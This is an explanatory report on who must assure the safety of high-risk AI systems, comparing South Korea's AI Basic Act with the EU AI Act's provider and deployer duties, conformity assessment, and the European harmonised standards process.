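# High-risk AI regulation and the question of who must assure safety

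## What it means to assure safety, and who could be made responsible

High-risk AI regulation places stricter duties on companies when an AI system can seriously affect people's health, safety or rights. These laws usually classify a system as high-risk if it is used in a listed area, such as hiring, lending, medical devices or policing. The companies behind the system must then reduce risk, keep documents and arrange for people to oversee it. The European Union adopted the best-known example, the AI Act, in 2024. South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force in January 2026.

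Laws on high-risk AI rarely specify which person must judge whether a system is safe enough, how they must judge it, or what they owe the public. An engineer who carelessly signs the drawings for a bridge can lose their licence. People who build software for sorting job applicants don't need a comparable licence, although several proposals would create one.

### From hazard to safety case

A hazard is a potential source of harm. For a tool that reads brain scans in a hospital and moves suspected strokes to the top of the radiologist's queue, one hazard is that it may fail to flag a stroke, so that the patient waits. Risk combines the likelihood of the harm with its severity, and residual risk is the risk that remains after protective measures. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 of every 1,000 scans show a stroke and the tool misses ten of them. The hospital has a radiologist read every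 scan within the hour, flagged or not, and the radiologist catches eight of the ten. The residual risk is then two missed strokes per 1,000 scans, plus any harm the delay did to the other eight patients.

Even this simple calculation requires some judgement. The eight-in-ten figure may come from radiologists who had not seen the tool's answer, and a radiologist who has just read "no stroke" may look less carefully. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, see a clear risk that people who review AI output will rubber-stamp it.

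Nobody can determine from scans alone whether two missed strokes are tolerable. In *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, Fry (2025) draws on the regulation scholars Julia Black and Robert Baldwin to list five tasks for any risk-based regulator: define who or what is at risk, set the tolerable level of risk, assess the risks, sort them into categories, and assign institutions and resources to the categories. Somebody always sets the tolerable level, even if the regulator does not acknowledge doing so. European meat inspectors can test a carcass for salmonella, but Fry argues that nobody can calculate the probability or impact of harm for certain AI technologies.

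Safety assurance is the work of building confidence, justified by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given use. The specific use matters because good results at the hospitals that supplied the training scans are weak evidence that a tool is safe at a hospital with different scanners and older patients. Safety-critical industries often set out their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) recounts that the UK formally introduced the safety case for its nuclear industry in 1965, and that the practice has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram. For the stroke tool, the top claim would be that the tool is acceptably safe for sorting scans at this hospital, with supporting claims about each hazard below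 it and test results at the bottom.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), a critique of a document from the AI company Google DeepMind, indicates what a complete safety case contains. The case must define the system so that readers can tell what the argument covers. It needs a hazard log, which records the causes, consequences and severity of each hazard, and a summary that compares the residual risk with a target. It also needs monitoring, because an AI system can change quickly after approval, through further training or use in a new setting. Near misses and odd behaviour should lead to changes in the log.

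### Providers, deployers and auditors

The provider is the organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. American laws use the term "developer". The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own work, such as a hospital or an employer. An auditor is anyone outside the team that built the system who examines it and reports whether it meets a requirement. The auditor could be a consultancy, a university group or a notified body, an organisation that an EU member state designates to certify products before sale.

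The roles are less tidy in an actual product. One firm trains a general model for reading images. Another adapts it with brain scans and sells the stroke tool, and the hospital connects the tool to its own scanners and rotas. Reed and colleagues describe what each party in such a chain tends to know. They call the middle firm the deployer and the hospital the user, which differs from the EU Act's terms. The original developer knows the model's failure modes but has little idea where it will be used. The middle firm tailors the model to the setting where harm can occur, often with less technical skill than the developer. The hospital understands its patients but may know nothing of the limits the original developer's engineers found.

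Reed and colleagues give three reasons why the organisation that is supposed to manage a risk may miss it. Suppliers may keep what they know to themselves for commercial reasons. A supplier may not realise that it has created a risk. The risk may also arise only when components from different suppliers interact, and so first appear in use. An outside auditor who sees only one company's files will have much the same difficulty.

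AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, make safety even harder to assure. The user sets the goal and the agent chooses how to reach it, sometimes with the help of other AI systems that nobody examined beforehand. Evidence gathered before the sale therefore covers less of what the agent will do.

### The problem of many hands

If the stroke tool misses a bleed and the patient dies, many people will have contributed. One person picked the training scans, another set the threshold for a flag, a third accepted the test results, and a hospital manager cut staffing on the night rota. Each may have acted reasonably. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described this as the problem of "many hands", one of four barriers to accountability that she saw in a society dependent on computers. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Moss and colleagues, including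 Nissenbaum, 2022) returns to the problem and explains that the most visible cause of an accident is often far removed from the decisions that led to it.

Nissenbaum found the problem at four levels. Software comes from institutions in which no single person answers for every development decision. Separate teams within those institutions write separate modules. The finished program depends on other programs, which may be unreliable. It also runs on hardware, and investigators may be unable to tell a fault in the code from a fault in the machine.

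Machine learning adds to the list of people who could be made responsible. Cooper and colleagues follow a model from framing the problem, through choosing data, training and evaluation, to deployment and monitoring, with different people often working on each stage. Many developers also start from a model trained by another company, where many more people were involved.

A published error rate can make responsibility even harder to assign. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin cancer detector with an expected accuracy of 94 percent. If it performs at that level in clinics, its developers can describe every wrong diagnosis as expected. That description is statistically accurate, but it leaves out the person who decided that six wrong answers in a hundred were acceptable and who could explain why.

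Blame can still be traced in principle. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing harm through pre-trained components as a technical challenge that engineers can address. They also borrow the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, under which an actor has an enforceable obligation to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a regulator or a court, that can question, judge and perhaps punish it. The accountable actor need not be the one who caused the harm. A legislature can designate someone in advance because of their position or ability to explain, without waiting for an inquiry to establish who caused the harm.

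### Four kinds of responsibility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns against equating "responsible" with "liable to pay", as people often do in everyday talk, because focusing narrowly on who must compensate whom leaves out other useful aspects of responsibility, such as answerability. For AI safety, it helps to distinguish four kinds of responsibility.

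| Responsibility | Who carries it | To whom | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory duty | The company | The state | An order or a fine |
| Liability | The company | The person harmed | Damages |
| Duty of employment | The employee | The employer | A warning or dismissal |
| Professional obligation | A member of a regulated profession | The public | Discipline or loss of licence |

A law can impose regulatory duties and liability on a company without creating professional obligations for its employees. Suppose a statute requires the maker of the stroke tool to keep a risk file and to compensate patients whom the tool harms. The company gives the file to a data scientist, who notices that nearly all the test scans came from one hospital and concludes that the tool will miss more strokes at other hospitals. Her manager tells her to submit the file unchanged, and she does. If she is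 right about the tool, the regulator may fine the company and patients may sue it. But she owes a duty only to her employer. The statute does not oblige her to refuse, and no professional body would support her if she did.

The radiologist in this example is licensed and owes the patient a professional duty when reading the scan, but that duty does not cover the design of the tool. The radiologist is therefore the only individual who is personally accountable, despite having had the least to do with building the tool.

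According to Reed and colleagues, regulated organisations are normally responsible for compliance, and their employees answer to them. Employees only sometimes answer directly to the regulator as well. UK financial regulation is unusually explicit in assigning responsibility to individuals, through a regime for senior managers.

A serious argument against going further is that no one in the supply chain sees the whole system, so a law that placed the full burden on any one party would make that party liable for things it could not know or control. Reed and colleagues make this argument about organisations, and it applies more strongly to a single employee. Personal liability for every missed stroke would be hard to defend. But a duty to refuse to sign a claim that the evidence does not support is far narrower, and the data scientist could have met it with what she already knew.

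### Which laws have a high-risk category

The EU has the most developed duties for high-risk systems, but it has postponed the rules for stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring and credit scoring, until December 2027 (이, 2026, *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야*). Its transparency duties and its enforcement powers over general-purpose models began in August 2026 (이 and 남, 2026, *EU AI법 집행 본격화…"국내 영향 제한, 대응은 필수"*). South Korea's Act, which uses the term "high-impact AI", is in force. Colorado passed a high-risk law in 2024 and later repealed it. Canada's bill, which influenced the Korean wording, lapsed in January 2025. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) lists several more countries with cross-sector AI laws like the EU's. Those in Peru and Vietnam took effect in early 2026, while bills were still before the legislatures of Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Mexico that spring. The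 US federal government, the UK and Japan have relied mainly on guidance and sector-specific rules.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) reviewed public information on 24 countries' readiness to govern the most capable AI. Most did relatively well on institutions but worse on verification and accountability, and fewer than 30 percent had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. Because the review covers only published arrangements, actual practice could be better or worse.

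### South Korea's AI Basic Act

The *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), in CSET's English translation, defines high-impact AI as a system that could significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights and that operates in a listed area. These areas include energy, drinking water, healthcare, medical devices, nuclear facilities, transport, hiring and loan decisions, public services and the assessment of school pupils. The government can add areas by decree.

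Deciding who has the duties has proved harder than listing the areas. The Korean Act applies to "AI business operators", a single category for firms that develop AI and firms that use another firm's AI to provide products or services. Operators must protect "users". Park gives the example of a hiring tool that one company develops, another resells and an employer uses on job applicants. Under the EU Act, the developer and the employer both have duties that protect the applicant. Under the Korean ministry's guidelines, the developer and the reseller are operators, and the employer is the user they must protect. Operators would consider the applicant mainly in an impact assessment, which they need only "endeavour" to carry out and can omit without a fine. A hospital and its patients are in the same position as the employer and the applicant.

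The ministry chose this reading because it wanted to spare ordinary businesses across the economy. Park objects that risk law, such as environmental law, normally protects everyone a hazard can reach, and that a hospital or an employer can protect itself by contract. He led the drafting of a proposal to amend the Act, so he is not a neutral observer. But the text he quotes does refer to users. He concedes that the guidelines recommend some attention to other affected people, but adds that they do not bind the courts.

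Another gap concerns companies that build AI for their own use. *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026) reports an example that the lawyer Kang Ji-won gave at a seminar in Seoul in November 2026, of a bank that screens loan applications with its own model. Kang said the Act's wording leaves room for the bank to argue that it provides loans, not AI, and so is not an operator, but did not claim that such banks are exempt. If the argument succeeded, applicants might never learn that a model had scored their applications, and could hardly contest the results. At the same event, Jeong Jun-hwa of the National Assembly's research service criticised the Act for its thin treatment of compensation and of the division of responsibility between developers and the companies that run their systems.

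### Four questions

Four questions make it possible to compare regimes as different as a Korean statute and a hospital safety standard:

1. Who must reduce the risk?
2. Who checks that they have done so?
3. By what method?
4. Who answers personally if the judgement was wrong?

In South Korea the operator must reduce the risk. It needs a risk management plan, a plan for explaining results, a user protection plan, human oversight and documents to verify these measures. Park thinks developers cannot perform some of the tasks the guidelines give them, such as monitoring the system in use, without access to the place where it is used.

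The operator also makes the first check, deciding for itself whether its system is high-impact. It may ask the ministry to confirm the classification, but a confirmation does not certify that the system is safe. The ministry can also investigate, but according to the US government's International Trade Administration, it is generally not doing so during a grace period of at least a year, except after serious harm such as loss of life or human-rights violations.

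The ministry's guidelines on how operators should assure safety draw on a Korean industry guideline, a US risk management framework and the EU Act. Park finds them broad and procedural, with no measures tailored to particular uses. Under them, a maker of hiring software and an operator of trains would follow much the same steps.

The duties for high-impact AI do not address personal responsibility. The ministry can order an operator to correct or suspend a service, and fines can reach 30 million won (about 20,000 US dollars). The operator must also assign people to oversee the system, but this gives them no separate duty to the public.

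## The EU AI Act: duties for providers and deployers

The EU's AI Act divides the duties for a high-risk system between the company that provides it and the organisation that uses it, called the deployer. The provider must design the system to be safe, document it and assess it before sale. The deployer must follow the instructions and assign competent people to oversee the system. An employer that buys hiring software therefore has duties of its own, which it does not have under the Korean guidelines.

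The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but the main duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Most were to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. Duties for a list of sensitive uses, including hiring, now start on 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028. The main reasons EU lawmakers gave for the delay were that the technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up supervisory authorities.

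### Two routes into the high-risk class

The first route is for products. According to *Article 6*, a page of the European Commission's online edition of the Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, covered by an EU safety law listed in the Act's Annex I, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. The tool that sorts brain scans for suspected strokes would normally take this route, as a medical device.

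The 2026 regulation narrowed the meaning of "safety component". A component now counts if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. Software that only assists users, improves performance or adds convenience does not count, unless its failure would be dangerous. For example, a program that decides which lift to send to which floor exists for convenience, but it would be a safety component if a fault could make the lift move with its doors open. The maker therefore has to do some safety analysis, working out how the program might fail, before it can classify the program.

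The second route is the list of uses in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, gives exam scoring, credit scoring and CV-sorting software as examples.

According to the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, classification starts from the system's intended purpose as the provider specifies it. The Act's definition of that purpose covers what the provider says in advertisements and sales material as well as in the manual. A company therefore can't sell a tool as a way to find the best candidates while telling the regulator that it only files CVs.

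A provider can also decide that a system in an Annex III area is not high-risk after all. Article 6(3) allows this if the system poses no significant risk of harm and has one of four limited functions:

- performing a narrow procedural task
- improving the result of work that a person has already finished
- detecting departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing the human assessment
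- preparing material for an assessment

A program that converts CVs into a single file format would probably qualify for the exemption. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, such as a tool that ranks job applicants. In EU data protection law, profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate someone, for instance to predict how well they will work.

No authority has to approve the provider's decision to exempt itself. The provider writes down its assessment before sale, registers the system in an EU database and gives the assessment to national authorities on request. The 2026 regulation kept these steps but removed two items from the registration entry. A provider that wrongly exempts itself avoids the other high-risk duties until an authority examines its file. Some companies would then struggle to defend their decisions. According to *EU AI Act deployer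 evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, most teams have opinions about classification but few have a written policy or an approved decision.

### The Commission's guidelines

The Act gave the European Commission until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines on classification, with examples of systems that are and are not high-risk. The Commission missed the deadline and released its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May. It took comments until 23 July, according to its summary page, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported in *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026) that the Commission had scheduled the final version for the end of 2026.

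The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) will not be binding even in their final version, and the Commission acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A provider that follows the guidelines could still lose in court, though national authorities are likely to read Article 6 as the Commission does.

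The Commission has promised further guidelines on the requirements and on the duties of providers and deployers. The 2026 regulation sets no date for most of this guidance, but it requires advice by 1 August 2027 on combining the Act with product safety laws, and a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027. Sellers of hiring tools will therefore have three months to use the template before their duties begin. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, an academic article, concludes that the Act's safeguards need further guidance to remain effective as the technology changes.

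### What the provider must do before sale

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, contains the provider's current duties. They begin with risk management (Article 9), which continues for as long as the system is in use. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for normal use and foreseeable misuse, and revise the analysis as evidence comes in after sale. It must remove or reduce risks through design where technically feasible, control those it can't eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training.

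The provider must also test the system before sale against measures and thresholds it set in advance. A maker of hiring software might, for example, require equally qualified men and women to reach the top fifth of the ranking at rates no more than two percentage points apart. If it chose the threshold after seeing the results, it could pick one that the tool already met.

Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. It would not cover the risk from a hospital's decision to cut its night staff. For the risks it covers, the provider's measures must leave a residual risk that "is judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and overall. The European Commission's *Article 9* has the same wording. Neither the article nor the Act's definitions specify who makes that judgement.

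Article 10 requires training and test data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also reflect the setting in which people will use the system. A company that tested its stroke tool almost entirely on scans from one hospital would have trouble meeting this requirement if it sold the tool across Europe. The provider must look for biases that could harm people or lead to unlawful discrimination, and must take steps to correct them. It may process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, for this purpose if no other data will do and it applies strict safeguards.

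Before sale, the provider must write technical documentation that shows how the system meets the requirements (Article 11), and must keep it available to authorities for ten years. Smaller companies may use a simplified form. The system must record events automatically (Article 12) so that investigators can trace what it did. In the instructions (Article 13), the provider must tell the deployer what the system is for, how accurate it is, which circumstances could make it dangerous and, when appropriate, how well it works for particular groups of people.

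Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. The design must also help the overseer remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. These requirements concern what an overseer is able to do, and an overseer who can do all of this may still miss an error.

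Article 15 requires the provider to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to declare the system's accuracy in the instructions. A single minimum figure could hardly suit both a stroke detector and an exam marker, but because the Act sets none, the provider has wide discretion until technical standards supply more detail.

The provider also needs a quality management system (Article 17), a set of written policies and procedures that covers design, testing, data, suppliers, incident reports and record-keeping. It must include an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff. Small companies can scale the system to their size but must keep the rigour and protection the Act requires.

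### Who checks the provider's work

Before selling a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment. The European Commission's *Article 43* specifies who performs it. In seven of the eight Annex III areas, including hiring, school admissions, credit scoring and law enforcement, the provider performs it alone, through a procedure called internal control.

The law firm Mishcon de Reya reprints the three-step procedure in *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*. First, the provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17. It then examines its own technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the requirements. Finally, it verifies that its design process and monitoring plan match that documentation. If all three checks succeed, the provider draws up a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE mark.

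Biometric systems are the exception in Annex III because their providers may choose internal control only if they have applied harmonised standards or substitute specifications from the Commission. Otherwise, a notified body must examine the quality management system and the technical documentation. For AI in regulated products, the provider follows the procedure in the relevant product law, which often involves a notified body. Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it applies harmonised standards throughout, and the 2026 regulation confirms that adding AI does not remove this option.

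The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other seven areas without a new act of Parliament. Before doing so, it must consider how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. There is little evidence on how well internal control works, because the duties do not apply yet.

A provider that assesses its own system still produces a file that an authority can demand, and it risks a fine if the information in the file is misleading. But the people who judge the evidence work for the company that wants to sell the system. A regulator who reads the file two years later may find an error only after the system has processed thousands of applicants.

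### Monitoring and incidents after sale

The provider's duties continue once customers have the system. Under Article 72, it must collect and review experience from the system's use, following a written plan that forms part of the technical documentation. The Commission was going to impose a single template for these plans, but the 2026 regulation replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template so that companies can fit the plan to their own organisation.

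Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. If a hiring tool unlawfully marks down applicants because of their ethnicity, its provider may therefore have a serious incident to report. Someone must first detect the pattern, which is difficult for rejected applicants because each sees only the decision in their own case.

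A provider that has reason to think its system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. The provider must also tell the deployers.

### What the deployer must do

Deployers have fewer duties than providers. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires them to use the system according to its instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If deployers control the input data, they must ensure that it suits the system's purpose. They must also keep any automatically generated logs they control for at least six months.

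If a deployer has reason to believe that the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale. A deployer that uses an Annex III system to make or assist decisions about people must tell them so. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before introducing such a system at work.

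In practice, organisations may meet the duty to assign competent overseers only on paper. IAPP's article reports that teams point to an organisational chart and assume this is enough. Even if the chart lists a recruitment manager as the hiring tool's supervisor, she may lack the time to question its rankings or the authority to ignore them.

Some deployers must also assess an AI system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. *Article 27* applies this duty to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance, but it exempts AI used in critical infrastructure. *Recital 96* gives education, healthcare, social services and housing as examples of public services.

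The assessment describes how and how often the deployer will use the system, who is likely to be affected, the specific harms they face, how oversight will work and what will happen if the harms occur, including how people can complain. The deployer sends the result to the market surveillance authority using a template from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that helps enforce the Act. The template was still a draft in November 2026. Under the 2026 regulation, deployers may reuse relevant parts of the data protection assessment that they often have to produce. Article 27 does not require the authority to approve the assessment before the deployer starts using the system.

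### One hiring tool, three companies

Suppose Firm A trains a general-purpose language model. Firm B uses the model to build a tool that ranks job applicants from their CVs, and sells the tool under its own name. Employer C, a private retailer, buys the tool to fill jobs in its shops.

Firm A is not the provider of a high-risk system, because its model has no specific link to hiring. Separate rules apply to it as the maker of a general-purpose model. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, it must also make a written agreement with Firm B on the information, technical access and other help that B needs to comply. Suppliers of most free, open-source components are exempt from this duty, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not.

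Firm B is the provider, so it must manage the risks, test and document the tool, carry out the conformity assessment and monitor the tool after sale. If the rankings are biased, B can't excuse itself by showing that the bias came from A's model. B may never see the text A used to train the model, so it will depend heavily on tests of the finished tool. For example, it could submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name and compare their positions.

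Employer C is the deployer. It chooses recruiters who understand the tool and can overrule it, follows B's instructions, keeps the logs and tells applicants about the system. As a private retailer, it does not need a fundamental rights impact assessment, though a city council using the same tool to hire cleaners would.

Six months later, C's managers want the tool to favour people who are likely to stay in the job. If they adjust a setting that B included in its original assessment, C remains a deployer. But suppose C's technical staff retrain the tool on ten years of the company's own personnel records, which B never planned for. The records may reflect past discrimination, so the tool may no longer meet the Act's data requirements. Under the Act, a "substantial modification" is a change that the provider did not plan for and that either affects compliance or alters the purpose the provider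 assessed. Retraining the tool therefore makes C the provider of the modified version. C takes on all the provider duties and must carry out a new conformity assessment, even if it never sells the tool.

Firm B is then no longer the provider of C's version, but it must still help C. The 2026 regulation specifies that this means supplying adequate technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving C access for testing. The regulation also added fines for refusing. Employer C will also need a written agreement with Firm A, which it may never have dealt with.

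| Stage | Firm A | Firm B | Employer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| B sells the tool | Rules for general-purpose models; written agreement with B | Provider, with all high-risk duties | No duties yet |
| C uses it as instructed | As before | Provider; monitors, reports incidents and corrects faults | Deployer; oversees, keeps logs, informs applicants |
| C retrains it | Written agreement with C as well | Must share documents, known failures and test access | Provider of its own version, and still its deployer |

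C would also become the provider if it put its own name on the tool, although a contract could leave the provider's duties with B. If C used the tool on staff records to decide whom to make redundant, without altering the software, it would break its duty to follow the instructions. C might also become the provider, depending on whether a court would treat the new use as a change to the system.

An employer can become a provider without buying a hiring tool. If C's recruiters paste CVs into a general-purpose chatbot from Firm A and ask it to rank the applicants, C appears to become a provider under Article 25, which covers anyone who changes the purpose of an AI system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. But A has no duty to cooperate if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn the chatbot into a high-risk system, so C would be responsible for assessing the system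 without being able to demand its documentation.

These rules sensibly place the duties on whoever made the decisive change, but they depend on C noticing that it has become a provider. B's instructions must list the changes B planned for, so C can check them, though a personnel department in a hurry may not think to do so.

### Other changes in July 2026

If B lawfully sells even one copy of its hiring tool before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk duties unless it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption gives companies an incentive to launch early and then avoid significant design changes. It is hard to predict how many will do so, because sellers of AI software usually want to update it.

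The regulation also moved supervision of some systems from national authorities to the AI Office. The AI Office would supervise a hiring tool that Firm A built on its own model, as well as AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise most tools that combine one company's model with another company's software, so two similar hiring tools could have different supervisors.

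AI in machinery, such as factory robots, has moved largely out of the Act. The Commission must add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. For medical devices and other regulated products that remain in the Act, the Commission must identify by 2 August 2027 where existing product law gives equal protection. It can then limit the overlapping AI duties. Manufacturers will have fewer duplicate forms, but until the Commission decides, the maker of the stroke tool can't know exactly which parts of the Act will apply.

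### Does anyone have to sign?

Critics of the Act can fairly object that it does not require a named, qualified individual to certify a high-risk system as safe. Annex V does require the declaration of conformity to carry the signatory's name, function and signature, and Annex IV requires the responsible persons to sign test reports, but the Act sets no qualifications for either role. A sales director could sign the declaration, and would do so on behalf of the company, which takes sole responsibility for it.

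The accountability framework in Article 17 comes closer to assigning responsibility inside the company, because it requires the provider to write down who is responsible for what. The provider still decides whether any one person judges the residual risk. It could give a senior safety engineer the power to block a release, or divide the work among several committees.

The Act's clearest requirements for competent people concern the use of a system. The strictest applies to remote biometric identification, which compares faces or other features with a database. Two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, and the system's logs must record who they are. National or EU law can exempt police and border authorities from this rule if it would be disproportionate. The two people check whether the system has found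 the right person, not whether it was safe to put on sale.

Sector laws sometimes fill part of the gap. EU medical device law requires most manufacturers to have a person responsible for regulatory compliance. This person must have a relevant degree or several years' experience, and must ensure that devices are properly checked before release. The company that makes the stroke tool would need such a person, but Firm B, whose hiring tool is also classed as high-risk, would not.

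The 2026 regulation relaxed the AI literacy requirements for staff in general. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. They now have to take measures to support it, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The specific duty to choose competent overseers remains.

There is a good case for concentrating duties on companies. The company decides how much to spend on testing, which data to buy and when to launch, while an engineer who signs the file may control none of these. A company can also recall a product, which an individual usually can't, and it has the money to pay fines. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, a legal reference page, puts the maximum fine for breaking most operator duties at 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. For large companies the higher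 figure applies, so one with a turnover of 10 billion euros could face a fine of 300 million. Personal liability might also encourage a company to have a junior employee sign the file and then blame that person when something goes wrong.

The threat of a fine is weaker for smaller businesses. The 2026 regulation caps fines for small mid-sized companies at the lower of the two figures, which is 3 million euros for a company with a turnover of 100 million. The cap protects these companies from ruinous fines, but a company might also weigh a modest, uncertain fine against the certain cost of a delayed launch.

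Company fines and individual duties can work together. The threat of a large fine might persuade a manager to listen to the data scientist who doubts the stroke tool, but if he ignores her, the AI Act gives her no power to stop the sale. A rule requiring a qualified person to approve the evidence would give that person this power, while leaving the company liable for fines and recalls. The rule would help only if the law also protected that person from dismissal for refusing, and if there were enough qualified people.

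Member states may have little room to add duties for providers. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act fully harmonises providers' duties so that companies can sell the same product across the EU. It treats the impact assessment for public bodies as a minimum that national authorities may exceed. The Act also allows countries to give workers stronger protection when employers use AI. On this reading, a national parliament could probably demand more from an employer that uses a hiring tool, but only the EU could require a qualified person to approve the tool before sale.

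## European standards: who decides what is safe enough

The AI Act requires a high-risk system to have an acceptable residual risk and an appropriate level of accuracy, but it doesn't specify how the provider should establish either. The EU has written much of its product law this way since 1985. Legislators set the essential requirements, and private standards bodies supply the technical detail in harmonised standards.

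### From request to legal presumption

In May 2023, the European Commission asked two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on high-risk AI. Their members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries, including non-EU countries such as the UK and Türkiye. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten subjects for these standards: risk management, data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment.

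CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee, JTC 21, in June 2021 to draft the standards. Experts from companies, universities and civil society apply to join through their national standards body. When a draft is ready, the national bodies open it to public comment and vote on it, a stage called the enquiry. A second, formal vote normally follows. The Commission then reviews the finished standard and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

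That reference gives the standard its legal effect. A provider that follows a cited standard has a presumption of conformity, so authorities must accept that it meets the requirements the standard covers unless they can prove otherwise. Suppose Firm B, which sells the hiring tool, tests for bias exactly as a cited standard prescribes. An authority that suspected discrimination would have to show that the tool broke the Act despite those tests. Standards are voluntary, so a competitor could design its own tests and still comply, but it would have to show that its tool met the requirements.

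CEN and CENELEC have missed two deadlines for the standards. The Commission first wanted them by April 2025 and then extended the deadline to August 2025, according to *AI Act – Implementation timeline*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service (Marcelin, 2026). In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. The Commission later told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that the main problems concerned the level of technical detail, the scope of each standard and how the standards fitted together.

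In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC agreed on exceptional measures to finish the standards by the end of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a small group of experts, already active in the committee, who would complete six of the most delayed drafts. If the enquiry on a standard had a positive outcome, the bodies would skip the formal vote, and the committee would deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version. A dangerous gap that a hospital found in a draft could therefore remain in the published standard.

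### One finished standard and a set of drafts

EN 18286, on quality management, is the only standard with legal effect under the Act so far. CEN and CENELEC approved it in June 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, 2026). According to the digital regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert (2026), it became applicable on 14 October 2026, when the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal.

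The other subjects were still in draft in October 2026. The European trade union confederation ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the committee completed a draft on risk management in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission before the enquiry. Public comments on the draft closed in Germany on 11 November 2026, according to *AI Risk Management* (2026), a web page by the German standards body DIN.

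The draft on logging, transparency and human oversight went to enquiry in May 2026, and its catalogue entry, iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*, gives a publication date of 30 May 2027. The cybersecurity draft also went to enquiry in May and is due for publication in January 2027, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*. Drafts on datasets, bias and conformity assessment were still in development in July, according to *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a list of standards compiled that month by Luxembourg's quality portal, Portail Qualité. Another unfinished draft covers accuracy and robustness.

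If the catalogue is right, the oversight standard will appear about six months before the duties for hiring tools begin in December 2027. In those six months, the Commission must review the standard and companies must adapt to it. Marcelin notes that the Commission has not requested any standards for general-purpose models. It instead points developers to a code of practice, which gives them no presumption of conformity.

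### What EN 18286 requires inside a company

EN 18286 covers the quality management system that Article 17 of the Act requires. This scope is narrower than the promotional line "This standard changes everything" in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* suggests. In the draft that went to enquiry, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), "quality" means compliance with all the Act's requirements for providers. Adam Leon Smith writes in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that this meaning surprises many people new to regulatory quality management.

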